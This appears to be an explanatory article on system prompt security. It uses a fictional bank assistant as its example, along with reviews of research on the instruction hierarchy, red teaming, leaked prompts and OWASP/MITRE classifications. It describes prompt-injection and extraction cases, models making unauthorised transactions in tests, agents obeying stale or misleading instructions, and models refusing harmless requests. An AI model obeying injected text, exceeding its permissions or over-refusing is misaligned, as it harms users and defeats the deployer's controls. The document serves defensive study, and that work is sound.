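# Testing and hardening system prompts: standardised assessment and ad hoc red teaming

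## What a system prompt is and how its security is tested

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer gives to a large language model before any user types a message. It specifies the model's role, the tools it can use, its tone and what it should refuse. Users normally do not see it. The same model can act as a travel agent on one website and a tutor on another because each company writes its own system prompt. The prompt is also part of the application's attack surface, meaning the parts that an attacker can read, influence or exploit.

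Suppose that a fictional bank, Harrow Vale, gives its customer assistant this prompt:

> You are the customer assistant of Harrow Vale Bank. Use the account service to look up balances and make transfers. The password for the account service is EXAMPLE-7291. A customer may transfer at most £2,000 per day. If a customer asks about another person's account, reply: "Sorry, I cannot help with that."

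The text contains a credential (the password), a transaction limit and a refusal rule. All three resemble examples in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, where the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) warns developers not to use a system prompt as a security control.

### One stream of tokens

A language model takes a single input, a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. When a Harrow Vale customer asks a question, the application assembles this sequence by adding the customer's message after the stored system prompt. It may also search the bank's help pages and include the passages it finds. The model then produces its reply one token at a time, predicting each from all the tokens before it.

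Some replies contain a tool call, which is a structured request, such as a request for the balance of a particular account. The model cannot carry out the request, so the application runs it, appends the result to the sequence and lets the model continue. After a few exchanges, the sequence contains text from the bank, the customer, the model and the account service, and perhaps from a stranger who wrote the reference line on an incoming payment.

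*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes system messages, user messages, model outputs and tool outputs. Special tokens mark where each one starts and stops, but these tokens sit in the same sequence as everything else. A processor refuses privileged operations from ordinary programs, whatever those programs contain. A language model has no such mechanism, and only its training inclines it to treat text after a system marker as orders and text after a tool marker as information. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) accordingly describes role labels as conventions rather than an architectural separation.

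Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how closely models follow the convention. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of five roles: system, user, model reasoning, model reply and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from a model's internal activations which role's markers surrounded a token. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They applied the probe to a short gpt-oss-20b conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the probe put the average probability that the model's reasoning was reasoning at 85%. This figure was 83% without any markers and 85% when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user markers. In that last case, the probe gave the same reasoning text a 2% probability of coming from the user.

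That evidence comes from one conversation, and a probe shows what information the activations carry, which may not be what drives behaviour. Ye and colleagues therefore tested behaviour too, by attacking several models with text that imitated each model's own reasoning. The attacks succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time after another model rephrased the text in a different style and kept the argument. The markers were the same in both conditions, so the change in style caused the drop.

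### The instruction hierarchy

Conflicts between parts of the sequence are a security problem when an attacker writes one of the parts. Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction instead of the developer's. It is direct when the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect when the attacker plants it in content that the model reads later, such as a web page or that payment reference.

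Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI traced such attacks to models often giving a developer's instructions the same priority as text from users and third parties. They proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank content from tools. Models should still follow lower-level instructions that are consistent with higher ones, so a Harrow Vale customer who asks for an answer in Spanish should get one.

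To teach this, the team generated two kinds of training data. For compatible instructions, they split a compound request into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level text. The method made GPT-3.5 Turbo 63% better at resisting prompt extraction, the disclosure of a system prompt or information in it. Robustness to jailbreaks, which target a model's trained safety behaviour, rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The trained model also refused some harmless requests.

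OpenAI has since added a level, and its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool. "System" here means text from the model's provider, and the company that builds an application writes at the developer level. Harrow Vale's text would be a developer message under this order, though such text is still commonly called a "system prompt". One of OpenAI's examples is a maths tutor whose developer has told it not to give answers away. When a student asks for only the solution to an equation, the correct response is to begin factoring the equation with the student. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes a small set of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, alongside a larger set of defaults.

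Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the hierarchy as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the instructions at level i permit, counting down from the most trusted level. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each level narrows the set of responses left by the levels above it, but a level that would leave no responses has no effect. Harrow Vale's prompt removes every response that makes a transfer above £2,000. The request for Spanish narrows the remaining set further. A request to transfer £9,000 has no effect, because none of the remaining responses would satisfy it.

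Training models to follow this procedure has greatly improved test results. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, on simple conflicts that a short program could grade, while a second model kept searching for messages that would make the first break the rule. GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Larger models now score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in OpenAI's tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its successor defended successfully against 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and used the same approach in Astra's adversarial training, so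 the figures are better evidence about attacks of that kind than about unfamiliar ones.

Simply writing the order of priority into the prompt helps much less. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues found in a 2025 test, IHEval, that performance dropped sharply when instructions conflicted, and that stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped little. Other researchers have changed the model's architecture, for instance by adding a learned signal to each token to mark the role it came from.

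### Four ways a system prompt fails

Someone may get the model to disclose the prompt. If the prompt contains only advice on tone, disclosure does little harm. Harrow Vale's prompt, however, would expose the password, and if the account service accepts that password from outside the bank, anyone who has it can use the service without going through the assistant. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out that a model can reveal a secret while following a request that looks harmless.

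An attacker may instead override the prompt. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues report that in 2023 a customer got an American car dealership's sales bot to agree to sell a new vehicle for one dollar as a "legally binding offer". The vendor withdrew the bot. Such attacks embarrass the owner of an assistant that can only write text, but they can move money if the assistant has a transfer tool. The attacker may also be someone other than the user. In a 2025 case on the code-hosting site GitHub, a developer asked an AI assistant to check open issues, and instructions planted in one of them led it to publish data from the developer's private repository.

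Third, an employee, a contractor or an intruder with a stolen login could alter the prompt where the bank stores it. Nothing in the chat would look unusual, because the changed text arrives with the developer's authority. The instruction hierarchy does not help, because Guo and colleagues' procedure takes the higher level as given, so a model that applies it perfectly will follow the altered text. A single edit also reaches every conversation. If it raised Harrow Vale's limit to £200,000, and the account service had no limit of its own, the new figure would apply to every customer.

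Finally, the model may obey a prompt that is wrong. Harrow Vale's refusal rule turns away a customer who manages her father's account under a power of attorney, and another who reports that money stolen from him has gone into a stranger's account. The transfer limit applies per day, but the prompt does not tell the model how to find out what the customer has already sent, so a model that checks each transfer separately would let through five transfers of £2,000. These failures can happen without an attacker, and making the model more obedient would not fix them.

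Permissions also increase the harm a model can do through ordinary misjudgement. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted unintended outcomes. Without further guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and GPT-6 Astra in 6.8%. When OpenAI gave the models a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. OpenAI designed the tests to be adversarial, so these are not rates for everyday use. Written instructions can restrain a model with tools, especially a less careful one, but they did not eliminate unauthorised transactions in either model.

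### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites that use databases. Applications query these databases in a language called SQL. If an application pastes a visitor's text directly into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and make the database run it. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database treats it as data.

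Wallace and colleagues drew on this history in 2024. Computing had solved SQL injection by refusing to treat user input as privileged instructions, and they intended the instruction hierarchy to give language models a corresponding notion of privilege. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December 2025, warns against the comparison. It is signed by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. He argues that a developer can enforce the difference between commands and data in a database because the engine processes them differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token and has no underlying distinction to enforce. In his view, detecting attacks, training models to prioritise instructions and marking some text as data all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He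 concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

He hedges the forecast with "very possible" and later "a good chance", and he does not prove that a future architecture could not separate the two. His claim about present models is firmer, and later results are consistent with it. Training has made failures rarer, but a low failure rate on a set of attacks does not provide the guarantee of a parameterised query, which works for every input by construction.

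David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Once a model can call tools, he argues, developers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. They should therefore limit the system's actions with ordinary software whose behaviour does not depend on the model. He also endorses the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, Harrow Vale's assistant would lose its transfer tool while it read a stranger's payment reference. A language model may be a poor choice for an application where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

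### Ad hoc red teaming and standardised assessment

If some risk always remains, a developer needs to know how much. Testers try to find out in two ways, which differ in what the testers decide before they start.

In ad hoc red teaming, testers start with a target and a broad aim, such as getting Harrow Vale's assistant to reveal its password. They choose attacks as they go, drop those that fail, build on those that partly succeed, and stop when they run out of time or ideas. A standardised assessment fixes the procedure, test set and scoring rule in advance so that other people can repeat it and compare results. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), for example, contains conflicts between system and user instructions, and between user instructions and tool content, along with control cases that have no conflict. The controls let testers distinguish a model that ignores the instruction hierarchy from one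 that is bad at the task or refuses too much. Some vendors, such as the security company Mend.io with its AI Weakness Enumeration, promote standardised schemes as replacements for ad hoc testing.

Fixed tests and human red teaming can give very different impressions of one model. Guo and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5-Mini that scored 100% on a fixed internal test of prompt injection. Using tasks from their own collection, the researchers also had 127 paid workers attack it. The workers earned a bounty for success and could refine each attack after seeing the model's response. They broke the model in 11.7% of the tasks they attempted, compared with 36.2% for the untrained version. When a second copy of the model checked each response, the trained model's rate fell to 7.1%. The fixed test and the human campaign used different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to adaptation alone.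 But after a perfect score, the fixed test could not show further improvement or remaining flaws, while the campaign still found failures. Ye and colleagues cite a more extreme result from Nasr and others (2025), in which human red teamers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

Such percentages depend on what the tester counts. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but an "attempt" can be one message or an afternoon's work. In Guo and colleagues' campaign, attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks but in only 0.4% of attempts, because workers made about 52 attempts at each task. The results for GPT-6 Astra show the same effect. Its 99.79% rate of resisting indirect attacks is an average per query. On a separate set of 1,810 attacks curated by the testing company Gray Swan, OpenAI estimates that an attacker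 with 15 attempts succeeds 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fifteen independent attempts at a failure rate of 0.21% would give the attacker about a 3% chance of success, so repetition explains part of the difference. Gray Swan's choice of attacks and scenarios may explain much of the rest.

Testers often fix some parts of a test and leave others free. Guo and colleagues let their workers write any attack they liked, but a program decided whether it had succeeded. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also allowed any attack, and judged success by whether the target printed a secret string exactly. Where success is harder to define, testers may use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a response counts as a failure, and any mistakes it makes affect the score.

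All these methods attack a running system, but a reviewer can also read the prompt, with or without a fixed checklist. Anyone who reads Harrow Vale's prompt will find the password at once, and a careful reader will notice that the daily limit comes with no daily total. These are weaknesses, which are flaws that could lead to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit in a particular system, and reviewers often cannot tell from the prompt alone whether one exists. The account service might accept the password only from the bank's own servers. It might enforce the £2,000 limit itself, in which case an attacker who talks the model out of the limit gains nothing.

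An attack on the running application can answer such questions, at least for one model, one version and one set of tools. A successful attack proves that the vulnerability exists, but after a failed one, another tester may still succeed with a different approach. Attacks are also a poor way to find refusal rules that wrong honest customers, because attackers do not behave like them. If someone alters the prompt at source, the bank can catch this only by comparing the prompt in use with the version it approved, not by attacking the application or reading the altered text. Reading does have the advantage that it needs no access to the application. For example, outsiders have extracted the system prompts of more than 30 AI products and posted them on GitHub, where anyone can examine the wording.

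## What 407 leaked and published system prompts contain

The collections of extracted prompts on GitHub are now large enough to study statistically. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, merged four of them into a corpus of 407 prompts from 62 vendors. They measured what the prompts contain, how much of their text also appears in other vendors' prompts, and how they change between releases. Earlier security researchers had mostly studied whether an attacker could extract or override a system prompt.

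### The collections

The four collections are community projects. The largest, by Ásgeir Thor Johnson, supplied 231 files, and the others supplied 112, 66 and 30. The paper does not explain why these add up to 439 rather than 407, although the researchers excluded material such as licences, build scripts and tool definitions with no written instructions.

Only 31 of the 407 files are official, and all of them are prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude chat applications. The other 376 are leaked or reconstructed, and the collectors keep loose records. *CL4R1T4S* (Pliny, 2025) asks contributors for the extraction date only "if known" and makes context notes optional. LeakHub, a platform for checking leaks, treats a prompt as verified once two users have confirmed it. Collectors also edit what they post. *Configuration, Not Conscience* takes more than half its files from Johnson, and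 *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) quotes him as saying he uploaded many files while trying to make one Claude prompt "human-readable". He also mentions complications in getting Claude to write the prompt out.

Some collectors also have a commercial interest. x1xhlol's *system prompts and models of ai tools* mixes leaked prompts with open-source ones and advertises the maintainer's company, which audits start-ups for leaks. 0DIN's *System Prompts* is a catalogue of leaks for paying subscribers.

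Several collections may hold the same prompt, so Patsakis and colleagues looked for near-duplicates. They broke each prompt into every run of five consecutive words. If A and B are the sets of runs from two prompts, their Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of runs that appear in both prompts divided by the number that appear in either. Take Harrow Vale's rule, "A customer may transfer at most £2,000 per day". It has nine words and therefore five runs. Changing the limit to £5,000 alters three of them, so the two versions share two runs out of eight and score 0.25. The same edit in a prompt of 5,000 words would hardly affect the score.

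The researchers treated two prompts from one vendor as duplicates if they scored at least 0.85, unless the filenames gave different model versions. Without that exception, they would have merged two Anthropic prompts that scored 0.97 but were for different models. They found 29 clusters covering 66 files, so the corpus holds about 370 distinct documents. They kept the duplicates because agreement between collections is some evidence that a capture is accurate, at least when neither collector copied the other. The other 341 files have no second copy to compare.

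### What the words are about

A program measured the prompts' composition by splitting each one into blocks of roughly a paragraph and assigning each block to the category whose vocabulary it matched best. Patsakis and colleagues then checked 48 blocks, six from each category.

| Category | Share of classified words | Sampled blocks classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and protocols | 58.0% | 4 of 6 |
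| Formatting and style | 12.4% | 4 of 6 |
| Memory and context | 7.4% | 5 of 6 |
| Safety policy | 5.4% | 4 of 6 |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% | 5 of 6 |
| Legal and intellectual property | 2.1% | 6 of 6 |
| Injection boundaries | 0.2% | 5 of 6 |
| Other | 11.7% | 2 of 6 |

The classifier was right on 35 of the 48 blocks, or 73%. The check was automated and based on keywords, and six blocks per category are too few to give a reliable error rate. However, the main result might hold even if the error rate were large. If a third of the words in the tool category belonged elsewhere, tools would still account for about 39% of the text, three times the share of formatting. Tools were also more common than harmful content among the 4,725 lines with emphatic terms such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", where 639 lines concerned tool protocols and 56 concerned harmful content.

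The 0.2% figure for injection boundaries (text that tells the model which content it must not take orders from) is less reliable. The program labelled whole blocks, so a sentence about ignoring commands in web pages counted as tool text if it was in a paragraph about the browser. The check also measured only how often the boundary label was correct, not how many such blocks the program missed.

Instructions that make up a small share of a prompt's words can still have a large effect. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) judged 3,249 instructions from 88 commercial products and found that roughly 40% of the products had at least one that worked against users. One prompt told the model to assume that a terminal command had succeeded if the expected output did not appear. An agent that obeys that one sentence could carry on after a failed backup and delete the original files.

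### Defences written into prompts

In a separate search, Patsakis and colleagues checked 95 prompts, the longest of each product type from each vendor, for five defensive techniques. These were forbidding the model to disclose the prompt, ranking the sources of instructions, marking outside text as data, telling the model to ignore instructions inside such text, and explicitly telling it to refuse jailbreaks. They found at least one technique in prompts from 35 of the 62 vendors, but only seven vendors, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, used three or more.

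Most of the 35 prompts relied on non-disclosure instructions alone, which address attempts to extract the prompt but not attempts to override it. Many of these prompts leaked anyway, but the corpus excludes prompts that stayed secret, so it can't show how often non-disclosure instructions fail.

The other 27 vendors may still have defences. The detector may have missed a paraphrase, or the defence may be in a file outside the subset. A vendor may also rely on a model trained to follow the instruction hierarchy, or on limits in ordinary software, as David C recommends, and neither would appear in the prompt.

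### Published and leaked Claude prompts

For five Claude models (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5), the corpus includes both the prompt Anthropic published and a leaked version. The published prompts average 3,080 words, of which the classifier assigned 34.5% to safety policy and 17.1% to tools. The leaked versions average 20,215 words, with 8.9% on safety policy and 57.2% on tools. Despite the smaller share, the leaked versions contain more safety text, roughly 1,800 words compared with 1,100. They also contain more than 11,000 words about tools, compared with about 500 in the published prompts.

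In four of the pairs, the leaked file contains between 76% and 94% of the five-word sequences in the published text. For Sonnet 4.6, the figure is 38%. The high figures suggest that most of the leaks reproduce the published part well, but there is no official text to compare with the remaining 17,000 or so words.

Anthropic's *System prompts* page describes the published text as the "core" prompt for the Claude website and mobile apps. Updates to it do not apply to the programming interface that other companies use. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the published text omits the descriptions of Claude's tools. Claude listed 23 tools when he asked.

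A later comparison, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026), shows how this can mislead a reader. The published prompt for Fable 5 let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. The prompt for Fable 5.1 does not mention the tool for ending conversations, so a reader might conclude that Anthropic had removed it. When Willison asked, Claude described detailed rules for using it and attributed them to a separate, unpublished block that the application adds. That is the model's own account, but it agrees with the pattern in the matched pairs.

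An outside assessor with only the published text can examine many of the rules on safety and tone, but can't establish what each tool accepts, when Claude must ask for approval or how it should treat text that a tool returns. All three matter for indirect prompt injection. Claude may also still have rules that the published text omits. The leaked version contains more to examine, but it may be inaccurate or out of date.

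Assessors have better material for some coding agents, programs that write and run code for a developer. Mason (2026) took the prompts for *Arbiter* from published sources: the companies' public repositories for OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and the published software package for Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Text shared between vendors

Patsakis and colleagues looked for copied passages by measuring containment, the share of one prompt's five-word runs that also occur in another. The measure suits prompts of unequal length, because a short prompt copied whole into a long one scores 100%. The coding agent RooCode has 54% of its runs in common with Cline. RooCode is an open-source offshoot of Cline, so this overlap was expected and suggests that the measure works. Tencent's CodeBuddy has 50% in common with Cline, and the two prompts introduce the assistant in the same sentence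 apart from its name. Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser and Perplexity's browser assistant reach 40%, and both organise their injection defences around the same ranking of sources. The text alone cannot show whether one company copied the other.

Prompts for similar products mostly do not share wording. The prompts of Devin and GitHub Copilot CLI, two coding agents, score 0.893 on a measure of similarity in meaning but only 0.001 on shared five-word runs. Developers with the same problem seem to write similar instructions independently.

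Copying matters for security because a flaw in the original passes to every copy, although copying can also spread a well-written defence. If a shared passage describes approval for risky commands too vaguely, a tester who finds the flaw in one product has reason to look for it in the others. The vendor of a copy may also miss a later correction to the original. Patsakis and colleagues therefore describe reuse as a supply-chain concern. They did not test whether an attack on Cline also works on CodeBuddy, and differences in model, tools or permissions could prevent it.

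### Outdated and contradictory instructions

Prompts also contain details that can go out of date, such as web addresses, model names, software versions and dates. The prompt for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has 922 of these in 34,900 words. Many are repeats. For example, its 753 mentions of model identifiers refer to only 15 different ones. Some vendors remove old details. Willison found that the published prompt for Opus 4.6 named the US president, and that Anthropic dropped the line in 4.7, when the model's training data included that fact.

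An outdated detail becomes a security problem when the model acts on it. If Harrow Vale cut its daily limit to £1,000 but left £2,000 in the prompt, the assistant would keep approving transfers of up to £2,000. If an old web address passed to a new owner, the prompt would still direct the model there.

Experiments on coding agents show that models readily follow such text. Developers give these agents a project instruction file, which resembles a system prompt but usually reaches the model in a user message. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the file asked for one coding convention and the existing code used another. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Xu and Wu attribute this to the instruction hierarchy,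 because the file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output. When they added a sentence giving the code precedence, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices.

The effect depends on the task. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated procedure in 55 of 80, but never used an outdated file location in 84 runs. The errors occurred when the task led agents to the outdated line and gave them no other starting point. Agents also rarely gave the source of the information, so a user would have had little warning.

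*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists conflicting instructions and files that nobody updates among the common mistakes in configuring coding agents. Patsakis and colleagues found 286 prompts with language about both brevity and thoroughness, and 85 that told the model both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. Their program only detected whether both kinds of language appeared somewhere in a file, so it would flag a consistent prompt that requires short chat replies and thorough reports.

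Mason examined one prompt, Claude Code's, more closely. He divided it into 56 blocks, compared related pairs and labelled 21 problems, four of them direct contradictions. In all four, a general section required the agent always to use its to-do list, while the instructions for saving code prohibited it. That contradiction is fairly harmless, but all three prompts he studied also included instructions both to persist until a task was finished and to ask before acting on ambiguous tasks. If an agent can move money or delete files, which instruction it follows could determine whether the user gets to approve an action. Mason analysed only the text, so he did not establish how often these conflicts change what an agent does.

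### From text to risk

The same limitation applies to the whole corpus, because Patsakis and colleagues ran no attacks. They sensibly recommend that red teams test tool calls and data handling as well as conversational refusals. However, word counts do not show which attacks succeed or justify ranking vendors by the number of defences in their prompts.

A prompt may describe a tool that is not available in the product. The researchers could count mentions of shell access or file editing but could not see whether the vendor had switched them on, or whether separate software checked each call. A prompt can also leave out information about tools that the agent can still use. Mason found that the share of Claude Code's prompt devoted to tool definitions fell from 35% to 13% between two versions, because Anthropic had moved many of the definitions into a separate field of the request to the model.

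The corpus is more informative about flaws visible in the text, such as a password. Patsakis and colleagues ran PromptLint, an automated checker, on all 407 files, and it reported possible secrets in four. When they read those four, they found only instructions about access tokens and environment variables, not actual credentials. The checker may have missed other secrets, and collectors may have removed some before posting, but a password like Harrow Vale's does not appear to be common in leaked prompts.

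## How OWASP classifies system prompt weaknesses

A leaked system prompt may reveal rules, tool descriptions and refusal criteria even if it contains no password, and security organisations disagree about whether disclosing these is a flaw in itself. OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose contributors write free guidance on software security, addresses this question in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of the main risks to software that uses language models. The list has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline, according to Respan, a company that sells tools for testing AI agents.

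The 2023 list had no entry for system prompts. OWASP added one in the 2025 edition, then renamed and widened it in August 2026.

### System Prompt Leakage in the 2025 list

In the 2025 entry, LLM07:2025, OWASP describes four kinds of information that a leaked prompt can expose. Sensitive functionality includes credentials, such as Harrow Vale's password, and details of the system's architecture. An attacker who learns the type of database behind a tool, for example, can choose an SQL injection attack to suit it. Internal rules include limits on transactions or loans. Filtering criteria specify which requests the model should reject, as Harrow Vale's refusal sentence does. From permissions and user roles, an attacker can learn which role to aim for, such as an administrator role that can modify user records.

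OWASP nevertheless argues that the real risk comes from developers storing passwords in the prompt or relying on the language model alone to enforce permissions, rather than from disclosure itself. These flaws exist before anyone extracts the prompt. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules anyway by sending messages and observing the replies. For example, a Harrow Vale customer could find the transfer limit by asking to send £2,001.

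One of OWASP's examples doesn't fit this argument well. A bank's chatbot has a daily transaction limit of $5,000 in its prompt, and OWASP suggests that an attacker who learns this can make larger transactions. The attacker can do so only if no other part of the system enforces the limit, and in that case someone who had never seen the prompt might also talk the model into a larger transfer.

The four mitigations follow from the main argument:

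- Developers should keep credentials and permission structures in systems that the model does not directly access.
- They should avoid relying on the prompt where behaviour must be strict, and should filter harmful content, for instance, with an external system.
- They should put guardrails outside the model, such as a separate program that inspects its output. Training a model to keep its prompt secret can help, but OWASP does not regard it as a guarantee.
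- They should enforce authorisation in software that behaves predictably and that an auditor can check. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, several agents should share the work, each with only the privileges it needs.

At Harrow Vale, the application would hold the password and attach it when it made a tool call. The account service would check the customer's identity and add up the day's transfers. One agent could answer questions about opening hours without access to the transfer tool. The prompt might still mention the £2,000 limit so that the assistant could explain it, but a leak would reveal only what the bank already tells its customers.

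### Hidden Context Exposure in the 2026 list

The 3 August 2026 edition replaced the entry with LLM08:2026, Hidden Context Exposure. Hidden context is anything the application puts into the model's input without showing it to the user. Besides the system prompt, Respan lists developer instructions, policy text retrieved from a knowledge base, criteria for workflow steps, and tool schemas, which are structured descriptions of each tool and its inputs. The new entry also covers attackers who infer or reconstruct this material without getting the exact words.

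The wider category suits current products better because some, such as Claude Code, keep many tool definitions outside the system prompt. Under the old name, a tester could have argued that a leak of those definitions was out of scope.

SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* treats a leak as a security matter when the leaked content materially increases what an attacker can do. SecureFlag, which sells security training, gives the example of an attacker who extracts only tool schemas. The attacker obtains no credentials and bypasses no policy, but can use the tool names and parameters as targets for later prompt injection. Severity ranges from informational, when the context holds no secrets or security logic, to critical, when it holds credentials or authorisation depends on its secrecy.

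Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which quotes the new edition at length, describes exposure as amplifying other risks. A disclosed rule can make prompt injection more precise, and a disclosed tool schema can worsen excessive agency, the risk that comes from giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. OWASP's design advice has hardly changed. Developers should assume that attackers can discover hidden context, and should treat nothing in it as secret.

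### How OWASP produced the ranking

OWASP based its earlier rankings on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026, it also collected incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. OWASP's announcement (2026) mentions only "thousands" of incidents, but Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, gave the exact figures to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The project gathered 7,714 incidents, and its automated classifiers identified 6,639 of them (86%) as detailed enough to sort. Invicti reports the same numbers.

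The practitioner vote carries 75% of the weight and the incident record 25%. The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that they did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' consensus. The incident record's share was still enough to move an entry when the two sources differed widely.

They differed most visibly on prompt injection. Practitioners put it first, but it would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone. Suppose that OWASP had simply averaged positions in the two lists. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the record, would have scored at least

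0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

If Sensitive Information Disclosure came second in both lists, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. Prompt injection stayed first, so OWASP must have combined something more detailed than positions, such as the size of each entry's vote, or applied further judgement.

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its view that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried, or if companies fixed attacks on their own chatbots without disclosing them. For misinformation, which came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, OWASP instead concludes that practitioners underestimate the risk. Both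 explanations may be right, but a count of public incidents cannot confirm either.

Hidden Context Exposure ranked eighth, one place below its predecessor. The drop does not mean leaks have become rarer or less harmful, because the category also changed and each entry's rank depends on the others. The ranking also describes applications in general, so a working password in an assistant's prompt is an urgent problem wherever the category ranks.

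### Weaknesses, attacks and authoring errors

OWASP's entry classifies a risk, something bad that could happen to an application. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, separately catalogues underlying flaws in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). *CWE-1427*, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's directives. MITRE classes this as a form of command injection, which also includes attacks on operating-system commands.

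MITRE's first example is an application that compares two entries in the CWE list. It pastes whatever the user types into a prompt, so a user can add an instruction after an entry's number. The fix is to accept only text in the form of a CWE number. This works because valid input has a rigid format, but Harrow Vale's assistant has to accept ordinary sentences, so the bank cannot use the same fix. MITRE rates the effectiveness of sanitising input as "High", which is hard to reconcile with David C's argument that a language model has no underlying distinction between commands and data.

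In the second example, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its system prompt and reveals it when a user asks about the secret. MITRE first recommends adding instructions that tell the agent to refuse, and claims that they significantly reduce the risk. However, the corrected prompt also omits the token, so the example gives no evidence that the instructions protect a secret. MITRE then suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether, which matches OWASP's advice.

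ATLAS, another MITRE catalogue, classifies what attackers do to AI systems. Its entry *Extract LLM System Prompt* describes two ways to obtain a prompt, which are prompt injection and reading it from a configuration file. The second needs no conversation with the model, so a test run only through the chat window would miss it. MITRE's stated concern is intellectual property, since a prompt can be part of a company's competitive advantage.

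ATLAS also describes system prompt extraction under a second heading. In MITRE's *System Prompt*, the attacker wants to learn what the system can do and get around its guardrails. PromptRiskDB's *Extract LLM System Prompt*, a page from a third-party copy of ATLAS, lists extraction under exfiltration, the theft of data. PromptRiskDB's *Discover LLM System Information* lists the broader technique under discovery, or reconnaissance. A tester who finds a leak may need both labels, because an attacker can copy a prompt to sell it or study it to plan another attack.

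The fourth scheme classifies mistakes in prompts. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, reviewed research papers and guidance from model providers, and grouped recurring defects into six categories:

- Specification and intent, such as ambiguous or conflicting instructions.
- Input and content, such as false information or malicious instructions from a user.
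- Structure and formatting, such as failing to separate the developer's text from the user's.
- Context and memory, such as leaving out information that the model needs.
- Performance and efficiency, such as excessive length.
- Maintainability and engineering, such as changing a prompt without testing it.

Prompt injection falls into two of Tian and colleagues' categories, although they meant the categories not to overlap. They list malicious input under content and missing role separation under structure, but the first is an attack and the second is a flaw that lets it succeed. They also define a defect as something that makes the output deviate from the user's intent. That definition suits a coding assistant that misunderstands a request, but it suits security less well, because when an attacker asks for a password and receives it, the output matches the user's intent.

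### Harrow Vale's prompt under the four schemes

Harrow Vale's prompt contains five instructions, and the schemes apply to them as follows.

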